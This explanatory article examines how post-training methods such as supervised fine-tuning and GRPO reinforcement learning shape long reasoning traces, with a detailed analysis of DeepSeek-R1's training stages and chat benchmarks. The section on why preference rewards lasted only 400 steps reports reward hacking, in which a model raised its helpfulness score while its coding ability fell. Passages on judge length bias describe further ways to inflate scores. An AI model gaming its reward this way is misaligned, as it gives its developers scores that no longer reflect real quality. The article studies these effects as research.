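# Which Post-Training Methods Produce Extended Open-Ended Reasoning in Language Models

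## What extended open-ended reasoning is and how training could produce it

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer, in which they set out the problem, try an approach, check it and sometimes start again. Long traces first proved useful in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer. Models now also write them for open-ended tasks, such as advice, plans and essays, which have many acceptable answers and no automatic check. It is much less clear which part of training makes a model reason well on these tasks. The candidates are supervised training on written-out reasoning, reinforcement learning, and the choice of what the reinforcement learning rewards.

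### One question, answered twice

Suppose a user asks whether to take a two-year job abroad. The user's salary would rise from 50,000 to 60,000 euros. The user's partner earns 35,000 and could not work there for the first six months, and the user's father is ill. A model that answers at once might reply that the raise and the experience are attractive, that family matters too, and that the choice depends on the user's priorities. This reply is true but gives the user little help in deciding.

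A model that reasons before answering might start out no better. In its trace, it first drafts a recommendation to move because of the higher pay, then checks the figures. The raise brings in 20,000 euros over two years and the partner loses 17,500, so the household gains 2,500 before moving costs. The model drops the financial argument and considers the father's illness, which may affect the starting date more than the decision. In its final answer, it advises the user to treat the move as financially neutral, decide on career and family grounds, and ask the employer about a later start before replying.

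The second response differs from the first in three ways that people often conflate: its trace is longer, the trace contains deliberation, and the answer is better. Any of these can occur without the others. Length is measured in tokens, and a model can produce a thousand tokens by restating the question. To find deliberation, someone has to read the trace and look for weighing, checking and revising. A phrase like "let me reconsider" is weak evidence of deliberation if the draft after it matches the draft before it. Finding out whether the trace improved the answer requires comparing answers, because reading the trace isn't enough to tell.

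A trace can even lower a model's scores. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, instructed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to plan before responding. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, fell from 42.0% to 21.8%. They also trained a much smaller model to reason, and it usually wrote traces of about 260 tokens. Cutting the traces off before 128 tokens lowered its score on WildBench, another chat test, from 38.1 to 23.5 on a scale from −100 to 100. Pushing them past 512 tokens raised the score to 42.7. Cutting a trace off halfway is a rough test, since it puts the model in a situation it never met in training, but it bears on whether the trace contributes anything.

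In the strict sense, extended open-ended reasoning is a long trace on an open-ended task in which the model weighs, checks or revises ideas and so improves its answer.

### From base model to chat model

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text, so it may well follow the question about the job abroad with a second forum post on the same subject. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

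The post-training recipe has changed quickly. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022: supervised fine-tuning, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning. In 2025 DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning central, and in 2026 developers began to train many specialist models and merge them into one. Lambert also cites an estimate that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026.

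A finished chat model has therefore been through several kinds of training, and its reasoning habits could come from any of them. Intermediate versions of a model, when released, help identify which. For *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and published the model after each stage.

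**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce example responses token by token. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the next token $y_t$ after the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model gives each token of the example a higher probability. If the example includes a reasoning trace, every token of the trace is a target too. When a stronger model wrote the examples, the procedure goes by the name of distillation. SFT can thus teach the look of deliberation very directly, but the loss has no term for whether the deliberation helped.

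**Reinforcement learning (RL)** works on responses that the model samples itself. Write $z$ for the trace and $y$ for the answer. The general objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,(z,y)\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The goal is to maximize the average reward $R$ minus a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model, usually the one produced by SFT. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

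The main varieties of RL differ in what the model writes and where the reward comes from.

| Method | What the model writes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| RL from human feedback (RLHF) | Usually the answer alone | A reward model's score for the answer |
| RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | A trace, then the answer | 1 if the answer passes an automatic check, otherwise 0 |
| RL with a reward model after a trace | A trace, then the answer | A reward model's score for the answer |

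A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people, or another model, have marked the better one. Its loss is $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $r$ is the score, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability. Minimizing this loss raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. A reward model can score advice about a job abroad, which RLVR cannot do because there is no correct answer to check against, but its scores are only as good as its training pairs. Bhaskar and colleagues have the model write a trace before a reward model scores its answer, which amounts to RLHF with a trace added, or RLVR with a learned score in place of the automatic check.

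Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred response more likely relative to the other, as measured against a frozen reference model. It optimizes the same objective as RLHF without a separate reward model, and its standard form requires no sampling during training.

### How a reward on the answer reaches the trace

Much of the recent work on reasoning uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples several responses to one prompt and scores each against the others. The result for response $i$ is its advantage:

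$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If a model samples four responses to a mathematics problem and one is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the right response and 0.0625 for each wrong one. Their average is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The right response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right response more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, and limits how strongly it does so in one step.

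The exact figures depend on convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by three rather than four when computing the standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5. How the advantages change with difficulty matters more. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) expresses them through $q$, the fraction of correct responses, and for a correct response the advantage is $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. One success in 64 samples earns an advantage of 7.9, so a rare success is strongly reinforced. If all the samples fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and nothing is reinforced. RL of this kind can therefore only strengthen what the model already produces at least occasionally.

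In this form of GRPO, every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a useful check and a pointless digression in the successful response both get 1.73. RL can still favour the check because of differences between samples. Suppose all four traces begin by restating the problem, but only the right one and one of the wrong ones substitute the answer back to test it. The advantages for restating the problem are 1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which cancel out. The advantages for checking add up to 1.73 − 0.58 = 1.15. This calculation is rough, since the real update also depends on how likely each token was to begin with, but the principle holds. A reward on the answer alone shapes the trace only to the extent that habits in the trace correlate with better-scoring answers. Over many prompts, useful habits should become more common, but so will any habit that a flawed reward scores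 highly.

Trace length can also change for reasons that have little to do with thinking. The original GRPO averages the loss within each response, so a wrong response of 100 tokens gets a penalty of 0.0058 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets only 0.00058. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most RL software now averages over all the tokens in the group, which removes this difference. Two runs labeled GRPO can therefore treat length differently.

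Training can instead reward the trace itself. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a process reward, in which a separate model scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for the steps that end at or after it. This is harder for open-ended tasks, because someone has to know what a good step looks like. When Bhaskar and colleagues had a reward model score the trace together with the answer, their model's average over seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4. They suspect that a reward model built to score answers scores traces poorly. That seems right, though a reward model trained on traces might do better.

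*DeepSeekMath* also puts SFT and RL into a single formula, which makes it easier to see how they differ. Both adjust the probabilities of tokens in some text. SFT gives every token a weight of 1, in text that was fixed in advance and usually came from another source. The RL method GRPO uses text that the model has just written, and its weights can be positive or negative. SFT can therefore teach the model a habit it never shows, whether or not the habit is useful. RL selects among habits according to their results, but only after the model has produced them in its own samples.

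### How open-ended answers get their scores

For mathematics, improvement means more correct answers. For advice and essays, researchers mostly measure it with a judge model, a language model that grades or compares responses. Four benchmarks come up often.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) presents Arena-Hard, which uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The Arena-Hard judge first works out its own solution, then rates the pair of answers on a five-point scale, once in each order. According to *WildBench* (2024), more than half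 of these prompts concern coding and debugging, so a gain on Arena-Hard is weak evidence that a model gives better advice or writes better essays.

The other two benchmarks give the judge more guidance. WildBench consists of 1,024 tasks from real users' conversations with chatbots, each with a checklist of five to ten questions. The judge works through the checklist, then either scores an answer from 1 to 10 or rates how much better or worse it is than a baseline answer. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,239 writing requests. A language model draws up five criteria for each request, and a judge scores the answer out of ten on each criterion and averages the scores. WritingBench's specially trained judge picked the same winner as human annotators 83% of the time.

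The problem with this is that judges respond to length and formatting as well as substance. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that one version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. This is probably because longer answers often cover more, which makes length a clue to quality in ordinary use. People rely on the same clue, so a judge that follows it agrees with them quite well. Once developers start training models to score highly, however, length is no longer much of a clue. Headings, bold type and bulleted lists raise similar problems. In the case of the job abroad, an answer with six sections on visas, housing and schools could well beat a short one that gets the household's income right.

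Length control is meant to remove this advantage after the judging. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline's answer, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the length difference to zero and recompute the win rate to estimate what it would have been if the answers had been equally long. This narrowed the gap between the concise and detailed versions, to 41.9% against 51.6%, and raised the agreement between the benchmark's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

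Li and colleagues extend the correction to formatting. Asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for more detail raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5, but with style control the same request lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8. WildBench uses a cruder correction, counting a slight win as a tie if the winning answer is much longer.

These corrections deal with the form of the visible answer. They do not measure whether a trace was long or thoughtful, and they do not remove a judge's bias toward a confident tone or toward text from its own model family. The regression can separate length from quality only if a model has given both long and short answers, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes, and AlpacaEval does not check that it has. The 0.98 describes the ranking of 38 models of very different strength, so it is weaker evidence for most experiments on reasoning,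 which compare two versions of one small model that lie a few points apart.

### What a fair attribution needs

Wu and colleagues observe that reasoning models lead on WritingBench, but these scores don't isolate the effect of reasoning because the models differ in size, data and nearly every stage of training. DeepSeek-R1 scores 8.55, above the 7.95 of DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scores 8.15, about the same as its ordinary chat model at 8.16. A small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, rises from 7.43 to 8.46, almost level with DeepSeek-R1, after plain supervised fine-tuning on 24,000 writing examples. Wu and colleagues also report a closer comparison, of a writing model with and without reasoning, in which the version with reasoning did better on creative writing.

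Fairly attributing a result to one factor requires using the same base model and training prompts and changing only that factor. When Bhaskar and colleagues applied one RL recipe, without traces, directly to two base models of similar size, the benchmark averages were 25.4 for Llama and 33.5 for Qwen. When they kept the model and recipe and changed only the RL prompts, the average fell from 42.1 to as low as 37.1. Because differences like these could easily exceed the effect of a trace, they pair every model that writes a trace with one trained the same way without it.

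*DeepSeekMath* includes a small experiment that meets the standard. Two runs trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One run used solutions sampled from the starting model, and the other used solutions sampled from the model as it changed during training. The runs performed about equally early on, but the one with fresh samples then pulled clearly ahead on both benchmarks. Because little else differed between the runs, the source of the samples is the natural explanation for the gap.

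Adding a reasoning trace also gives the model more computation for each answer and, in SFT, more text to learn from. Comparing even well-matched runs with and without traces therefore measures the combined effect of the trace and these additions.

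## DeepSeek-R1: reasoning from reinforcement learning, conversation from later stages

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models that anyone could download. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, while DeepSeek-R1 also went through supervised fine-tuning and a round of training on preferences. The company wrote in its preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that reasoning behaviours emerged "naturally" in R1-Zero. The release prompted much similar work, and a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called the model "quite influential". In the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* that September, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write more cautiously that such behaviours "seemed to emerge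 organically". Their scores for each stage of R1's training show that its mathematics and conversation improved at different times.

### R1-Zero: a reward for the right answer

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning because Guo and colleagues suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit the approaches the model tried. The only instruction they gave the model was a short template with one pair of tags for its reasoning and another for its answer.

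The rewards came from fixed rules. An accuracy reward compared the final answer with a known one, or ran the model's code against tests. A format reward, with equal weight, checked for the tags. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in this training because it had seen models exploit them in long runs.

At each step of GRPO, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and training lasted 10,400 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses grew steadily longer during training. Reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, according to the supplement to the *Nature* paper.

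Response length and accuracy both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the 32,768-token limit on responses after 8,200 training steps, which complicates this picture of steady self-improvement. The word "wait", nearly absent early in training, also became much more common after about step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this sudden rise as an "aha moment" in the model's development, but the higher limit may explain part of it.

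R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, its reasoning was hard to read, and it did poorly at writing and general questions, which its training had left out. A larger model doesn't remove all of these problems. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a trillion-parameter model in much the same way and again reported poor readability, as well as redundant text.

### The four stages of R1

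DeepSeek built R1 by alternating supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and reported results for three intermediate models, called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

**Cold-start traces.** DeepSeek calls the data for this stage "cold-start", although it gave the model a warm start. DeepSeek sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 (the company's ordinary chat model) rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand of these traces to produce Dev1. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 usually writes "I". DeepSeek states in the supplement that this vivid style comes from "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and is not a sign of human-like intelligence. R1's musing tone therefore reflects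 an editorial decision and is not evidence of spontaneous thought.

DeepSeek then produced Dev2 by repeating R1-Zero's reinforcement learning on reasoning, starting from Dev1 and adding a reward for the share of words in the trace that belonged to the intended language. In a separate test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language of traces consistent but slightly reduced coding performance.

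DeepSeek had the model produced by this training answer problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic, and collected about 600,000 correct responses. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, some reused from DeepSeek-V3's training. It then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole set to make Dev3. Dev3 therefore inherited none of the weight changes from reinforcement learning and learned its long reasoning by imitating text.

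The general examples matter most for open-ended reasoning. For some of them, DeepSeek prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write a trace before its answer, asking for short paragraphs, a natural tone and attention to the user's unstated needs. It left out the trace for greetings such as "hello". In one published example, the user wants a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". In the trace, the model settles on an underwater setting, considers two rhyme schemes, and plans two stanzas that hold back the surprise until the end. This planning is useful, but the model never drafts a line and then rejects it. The general examples are also short, averaging about 1,400 tokens, compared with 6,100 for mathematics.

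R1 learned to deliberate over poems through supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek prompted another model to deliberate, had people check the output, and trained R1 to reproduce it. Some of the habit might have carried over from mathematics anyway, but DeepSeek did not test this by training a version without these examples.

The last stage, reinforcement learning with preferences, ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek kept using rule-based rewards for reasoning problems, and in the final 400 steps it added general prompts and two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety model also scored the reasoning trace.

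### Where mathematics rose and where chat rose

The table gives Guo and colleagues' results for each model and for DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model but answers directly. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base + RL on reasoning | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base + cold-start traces | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
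| Dev2 | Dev1 + RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base + 800,000 supervised examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Dev3 + RL with preference rewards | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary chat post-training | 39.2 | 70.0 | 85.5 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning, the step from Dev1 to Dev2, raised scores by 15.0 points on AIME and 5.7 on AlpacaEval 2 but lowered the Arena-Hard score by 3.8. The drop is surprising because many Arena-Hard prompts concern coding, which this stage trained directly. The final stage added only 1.7 points on AIME but 25.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 16.7 on Arena-Hard.

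Dev3 is an even clearer case in which long, effective mathematical reasoning was not enough to improve conversation. It wrote long traces and scored twice as high on AIME as DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, but scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 on both chat benchmarks.

R1-Zero's chat scores were very low, but the judge saw only the text after the reasoning trace, where R1-Zero tended to give just a final answer. Much of the gain at Dev1 probably came from learning to write a proper reply, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning in the trace.

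The preference rewards are the most likely cause of the final jump in chat scores. They were active for only 400 of the 1,700 steps, but the earlier reinforcement learning without them had barely changed those scores. Some of the gain may reflect how DeepSeek trained its reward model, though. DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using a prompt in Arena-Hard's format, so the reward model learned from a judge much like the one that later graded R1. Human judgments provide some evidence that the gain wasn't only due to this similarity. In late January 2025, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena after a correction for style.

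DeepSeek did not run the last stage on a matching model without reasoning traces, which would have been the most important comparison for open-ended reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 is a poor substitute because its supervised data and reinforcement learning also differed from R1's. R1's chat scores therefore can't show how much its thinking contributed to its answers.

### Why the preference rewards lasted only 400 steps

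DeepSeek kept the preference training short because of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward. In one run of about 700 steps, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. This happened even though DeepSeek had matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data to keep the reward model from favouring answers for their length.

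Guo and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to keep improving a model on tasks where results can be checked reliably. They know of no reliable reward for writing and similar tasks, so for those they used supervised examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. They based this choice on the reward models available to them, so it remains open whether a better reward would support longer training on open-ended tasks, and how such training would affect the reasoning trace.

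### Did reinforcement learning create the reasoning?

The strongest evidence for emergence is that R1-Zero received no examples of reasoning after pretraining. But according to the supplement, the training text for its base model, V3-Base, included many reasoning traces in mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for self-reflection in the base model. They gave V3-Base 500 competition problems with the R1-Zero template and searched the responses using both a list of phrases and a judge model, to reduce false alarms. V3-Base already wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking" and proposed to check its work, though R1-Zero did so more often. Reinforcement learning had made an existing habit more common, as one would expect from a method that can only reinforce what the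 model sometimes produces. Later experiments with a number game test this directly by changing a model's habits before reinforcement learning.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* paper, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* that the method needed a base model that was already a decent guesser. This fits DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models, which brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. Those models started repeating themselves as their responses grew longer.

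One result supports DeepSeek's stronger claim. The company also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model, when traces from such models could not yet have spread across the web. After about 10,000 steps it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's instruction-tuned version. Copying from other reasoning models can't explain this gain. However, the model was already specialized in mathematics, and human-written solutions also contain checks and second attempts, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning created these habits.

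It is also unclear how much the reflection helped. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared those with and without reflection. The reflective responses were no more accurate than the others on nearly half of the questions. This comparison could understate the benefit of reflection, since a model may well reflect mainly when an attempt is already going badly.

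A smaller model can learn to produce long reasoning traces from another model's examples, without any reinforcement learning of its own. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model reached 72.6% after fine-tuning on R1's 800,000 supervised examples, which large-scale reinforcement learning had helped to produce.

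### Why responses grow longer

The growth in R1-Zero's responses looks like a model discovering that harder thinking pays. Liu and colleagues argue that part of such growth can come from the arithmetic of GRPO. Leaving out the limits on step size, the original algorithm increases

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\Big(\frac{\hat{A}_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid x,o_{i,<t})\Big)$$

where $G$ is the number of responses to the prompt $x$, $o_i$ is one whole response including its trace, and $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens. As already noted, dividing by length weakens the penalty per token on long wrong responses. It also gives short correct responses a stronger push than long ones, so the model drifts toward brief successes and long failures.

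Their correction, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model both ways. In both runs, responses lengthened as the reward rose. With the original GRPO, they kept lengthening after the rise in reward had slowed. With Dr. GRPO, they levelled off, and wrong answers became much shorter with no loss of accuracy. So some of the lengthening accompanied real improvement and some was a side effect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives the same bias and finds that a model trained on both right and wrong responses writes longer ones than a model trained only on right responses.

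It is harder to say whether this happened in R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues print a version of the GRPO formula that does not divide by length. Liu and colleagues' measurements also show little sign that failures were especially affected. From V3-Base to R1-Zero, the average correct response grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206, both about eightfold. But training that favors longer failures could lengthen successes too, because the model cannot predict which attempts will fail.

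Tang and colleagues report almost the reverse of Liu's result. In their first stage, they summed the loss over all tokens without dividing by length, to encourage longer responses, and the traces became excessively long and circular. They later restored the division to control length. In principle, an objective without the division should lengthen responses only if longer ones score better. Tang and colleagues also raised the token limit during training and used a different rule for clipping updates, so their result doesn't refute the derivation, but it does show that trace length depends on several training choices.

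*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on a flaw in the algorithm. It assumes that the data before reinforcement learning contain a few long worked solutions among many short answers. The main example is parity, where the model has to give the product of a row of numbers, each +1 or −1. This is very hard to learn from short examples, which state only the result, but easy to learn from long ones, which write out the running product one number at a time.

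After ordinary next-token training, the model writes a long solution with probability $p$, matching the data, and is then always right. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. Suppose reinforcement learning keeps only the correct responses and trains the model on them. The share of long solutions becomes

$$p' = \frac{p}{p+\frac{1-p}{2}} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

If 5% of responses are long at the start, the share rises to 9.5%, 17.4%, 29.6% and 45.7% over four rounds. Once the share passes one third, a model that always picks the most likely next token writes the long solution every time. In experiments with 50 numbers and a starting share of 25%, accuracy rose from chance to 100% within a few rounds, as responses grew from one token to 50. Training on next tokens alone had failed after about ten million examples.

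Tsilivis and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on grade-school mathematics problems, only 5% of which included a worked solution. Accuracy stalled until they switched to GRPO. The model's responses then grew longer, and it quickly caught up with a model that had seen every worked solution. It kept improving after that, with solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning data. The researchers attributed these solutions to material from pretraining.

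This account fits R1-Zero well, since V3-Base had been trained on worked solutions and sometimes checked its own work. But the proof covers a simplified linear model and assumes that the long examples are correct. It also depends on long responses earning more reward than short ones, which is true of the parity task by design but may not be true of advice or essays.

Once a model has learned to write at length, it can also do so on problems that don't need it. In *Anti-Length Shift* (2026), responses grew longer even on questions that the model always answered correctly, where GRPO gives zero advantage and therefore no direct training signal. Supervised fine-tuning also lengthened them.

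Extended reasoning does not reliably spread to open-ended tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares several ways of training a small Qwen base model. With automatic checks as the reward, the model's AlpacaEval responses shrank from 668 tokens to about 440. With a reward model, they averaged 400 tokens after training on mathematics prompts and 729 after training on chat prompts. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests rewards based on how probable the model finds a reference answer after its own reasoning. On tasks without an automatic check, the reasoning traces shrank to about ten tokens and never recovered, possibly because shorter traces earned more reward at the start.

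## The same maths problems taught by supervised data and by reinforcement learning

In early 2025, two small datasets, s1 and LIMO, suggested that supervised fine-tuning could produce mathematical reasoning with little data. Each paired about a thousand carefully chosen problems with long worked solutions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an existing chat model, on either set raised its mathematics scores without any reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than a thousand examples are often enough. It also cites an experiment in which ten examples with corrupted content still improved reasoning substantially. Those examples probably gave the model a format in which it could use what it already knew, since ten faulty examples can hardly teach mathematics.

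Training that improves a model's mathematics may not improve its other abilities. In 2025 Chu and colleagues summarised this concern as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". According to Yu and colleagues, Chu's group saw performance outside the training distribution fall steadily during supervised fine-tuning on a card game and a navigation task. However, the training examples Chu's group used contained no long reasoning traces, so the claim might not hold for data like s1's. Two later studies tested it on long traces, starting from the same base model, and reached opposite conclusions.

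### One set of problems, two methods

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, and 47,000 mathematics problems with known answers. For the supervised model, they had the larger Qwen3-32B solve the problems, kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, and trained on the full traces. For the RL model, they used GRPO and rewarded only correct answers, so it was given no worked solutions. They also trained a second supervised model on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its thinking mode switched off.

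Both methods went through the problems about one and a half times, but the comparison is fair only in that respect. GRPO sampled 16 responses per problem, or about 1.1 million attempts in total, while the supervised model saw about 70,000 solutions.

| Benchmark | Content | Base | SFT, with traces | SFT, no traces | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | Contest mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
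| AIME25 | Contest mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | Contest mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
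| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Instructions a program can check | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The two methods scored similarly on AIME24, with 52.0 for supervised traces and 55.7 for RL. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as putting a title in double angle brackets, the supervised model dropped from 69.2 to 42.3, while the RL model stayed at 70.0.

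To put transfer into one number, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index. For a group $g$ of benchmarks, they first average the relative gains over the base model:

$$G_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b\in g}\left(\frac{s_b}{s_b^{0}}-1\right), \qquad \text{TI}_g = 100\times\frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

Here $s_b$ is the trained model's score on benchmark $b$, $s_b^{0}$ is the base model's, and $n_g$ is the number of benchmarks in the group. A positive index means the other scores rose along with mathematics. The RL model's four mathematics scores rose by an average of 176% of their starting values, and its scores on the last four tests in the table, which the paper calls non-reasoning, rose by 52%, so its index for that group is 29.3. The supervised model with traces has an index of −41.2.

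The index is unreliable when the base score or the gain in mathematics is small, because it divides by both. The supervised model without traces barely improved at mathematics, so its index for the other reasoning tests is an implausibly high 741.5. The RL model's CoQA score rose from a base of 10.0 to 28.2, which accounts for 88% of its total relative gain on the non-reasoning group.

The paper prints 60.0 as the RL model's average for other reasoning, but the four scores in its row average 51.0. The lower figure is consistent with the printed 5.1-point lead over the supervised models. The printed indices for this group, 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for SFT with traces, also do not match the rows. Applying the formula gives about 84 for RL and 86 for SFT, almost all of it from ACPBench, so the index hardly separates the two methods on this group. RL does have an advantage on these tasks, but most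 of it comes from programming.

Huan and colleagues also computed the index for publicly available models. Every supervised model in their comparison has a negative index on non-reasoning tasks, including LIMO-32B at −6.7 and s1.1-32B, a later version of s1, at −36.8. Most of the RL models have a positive index, though DAPO-Qwen-32B is at −6.8. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because nearly all the supervised models started from chat models, which already followed instructions well and could lose some of that ability, while all the RL models started from base models.

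### Did the supervised models forget, or answer in the wrong form?

In HaluEval, the model must answer yes or no to whether a text contains false information, so random guessing would score about 50%. The supervised models scored 2.3% and 3.3%, too far below chance for forgetting to explain. Most likely, they wrote answers that the scoring program could not read as yes or no, perhaps worked solutions. The base model's score of 35.7% was also below chance.

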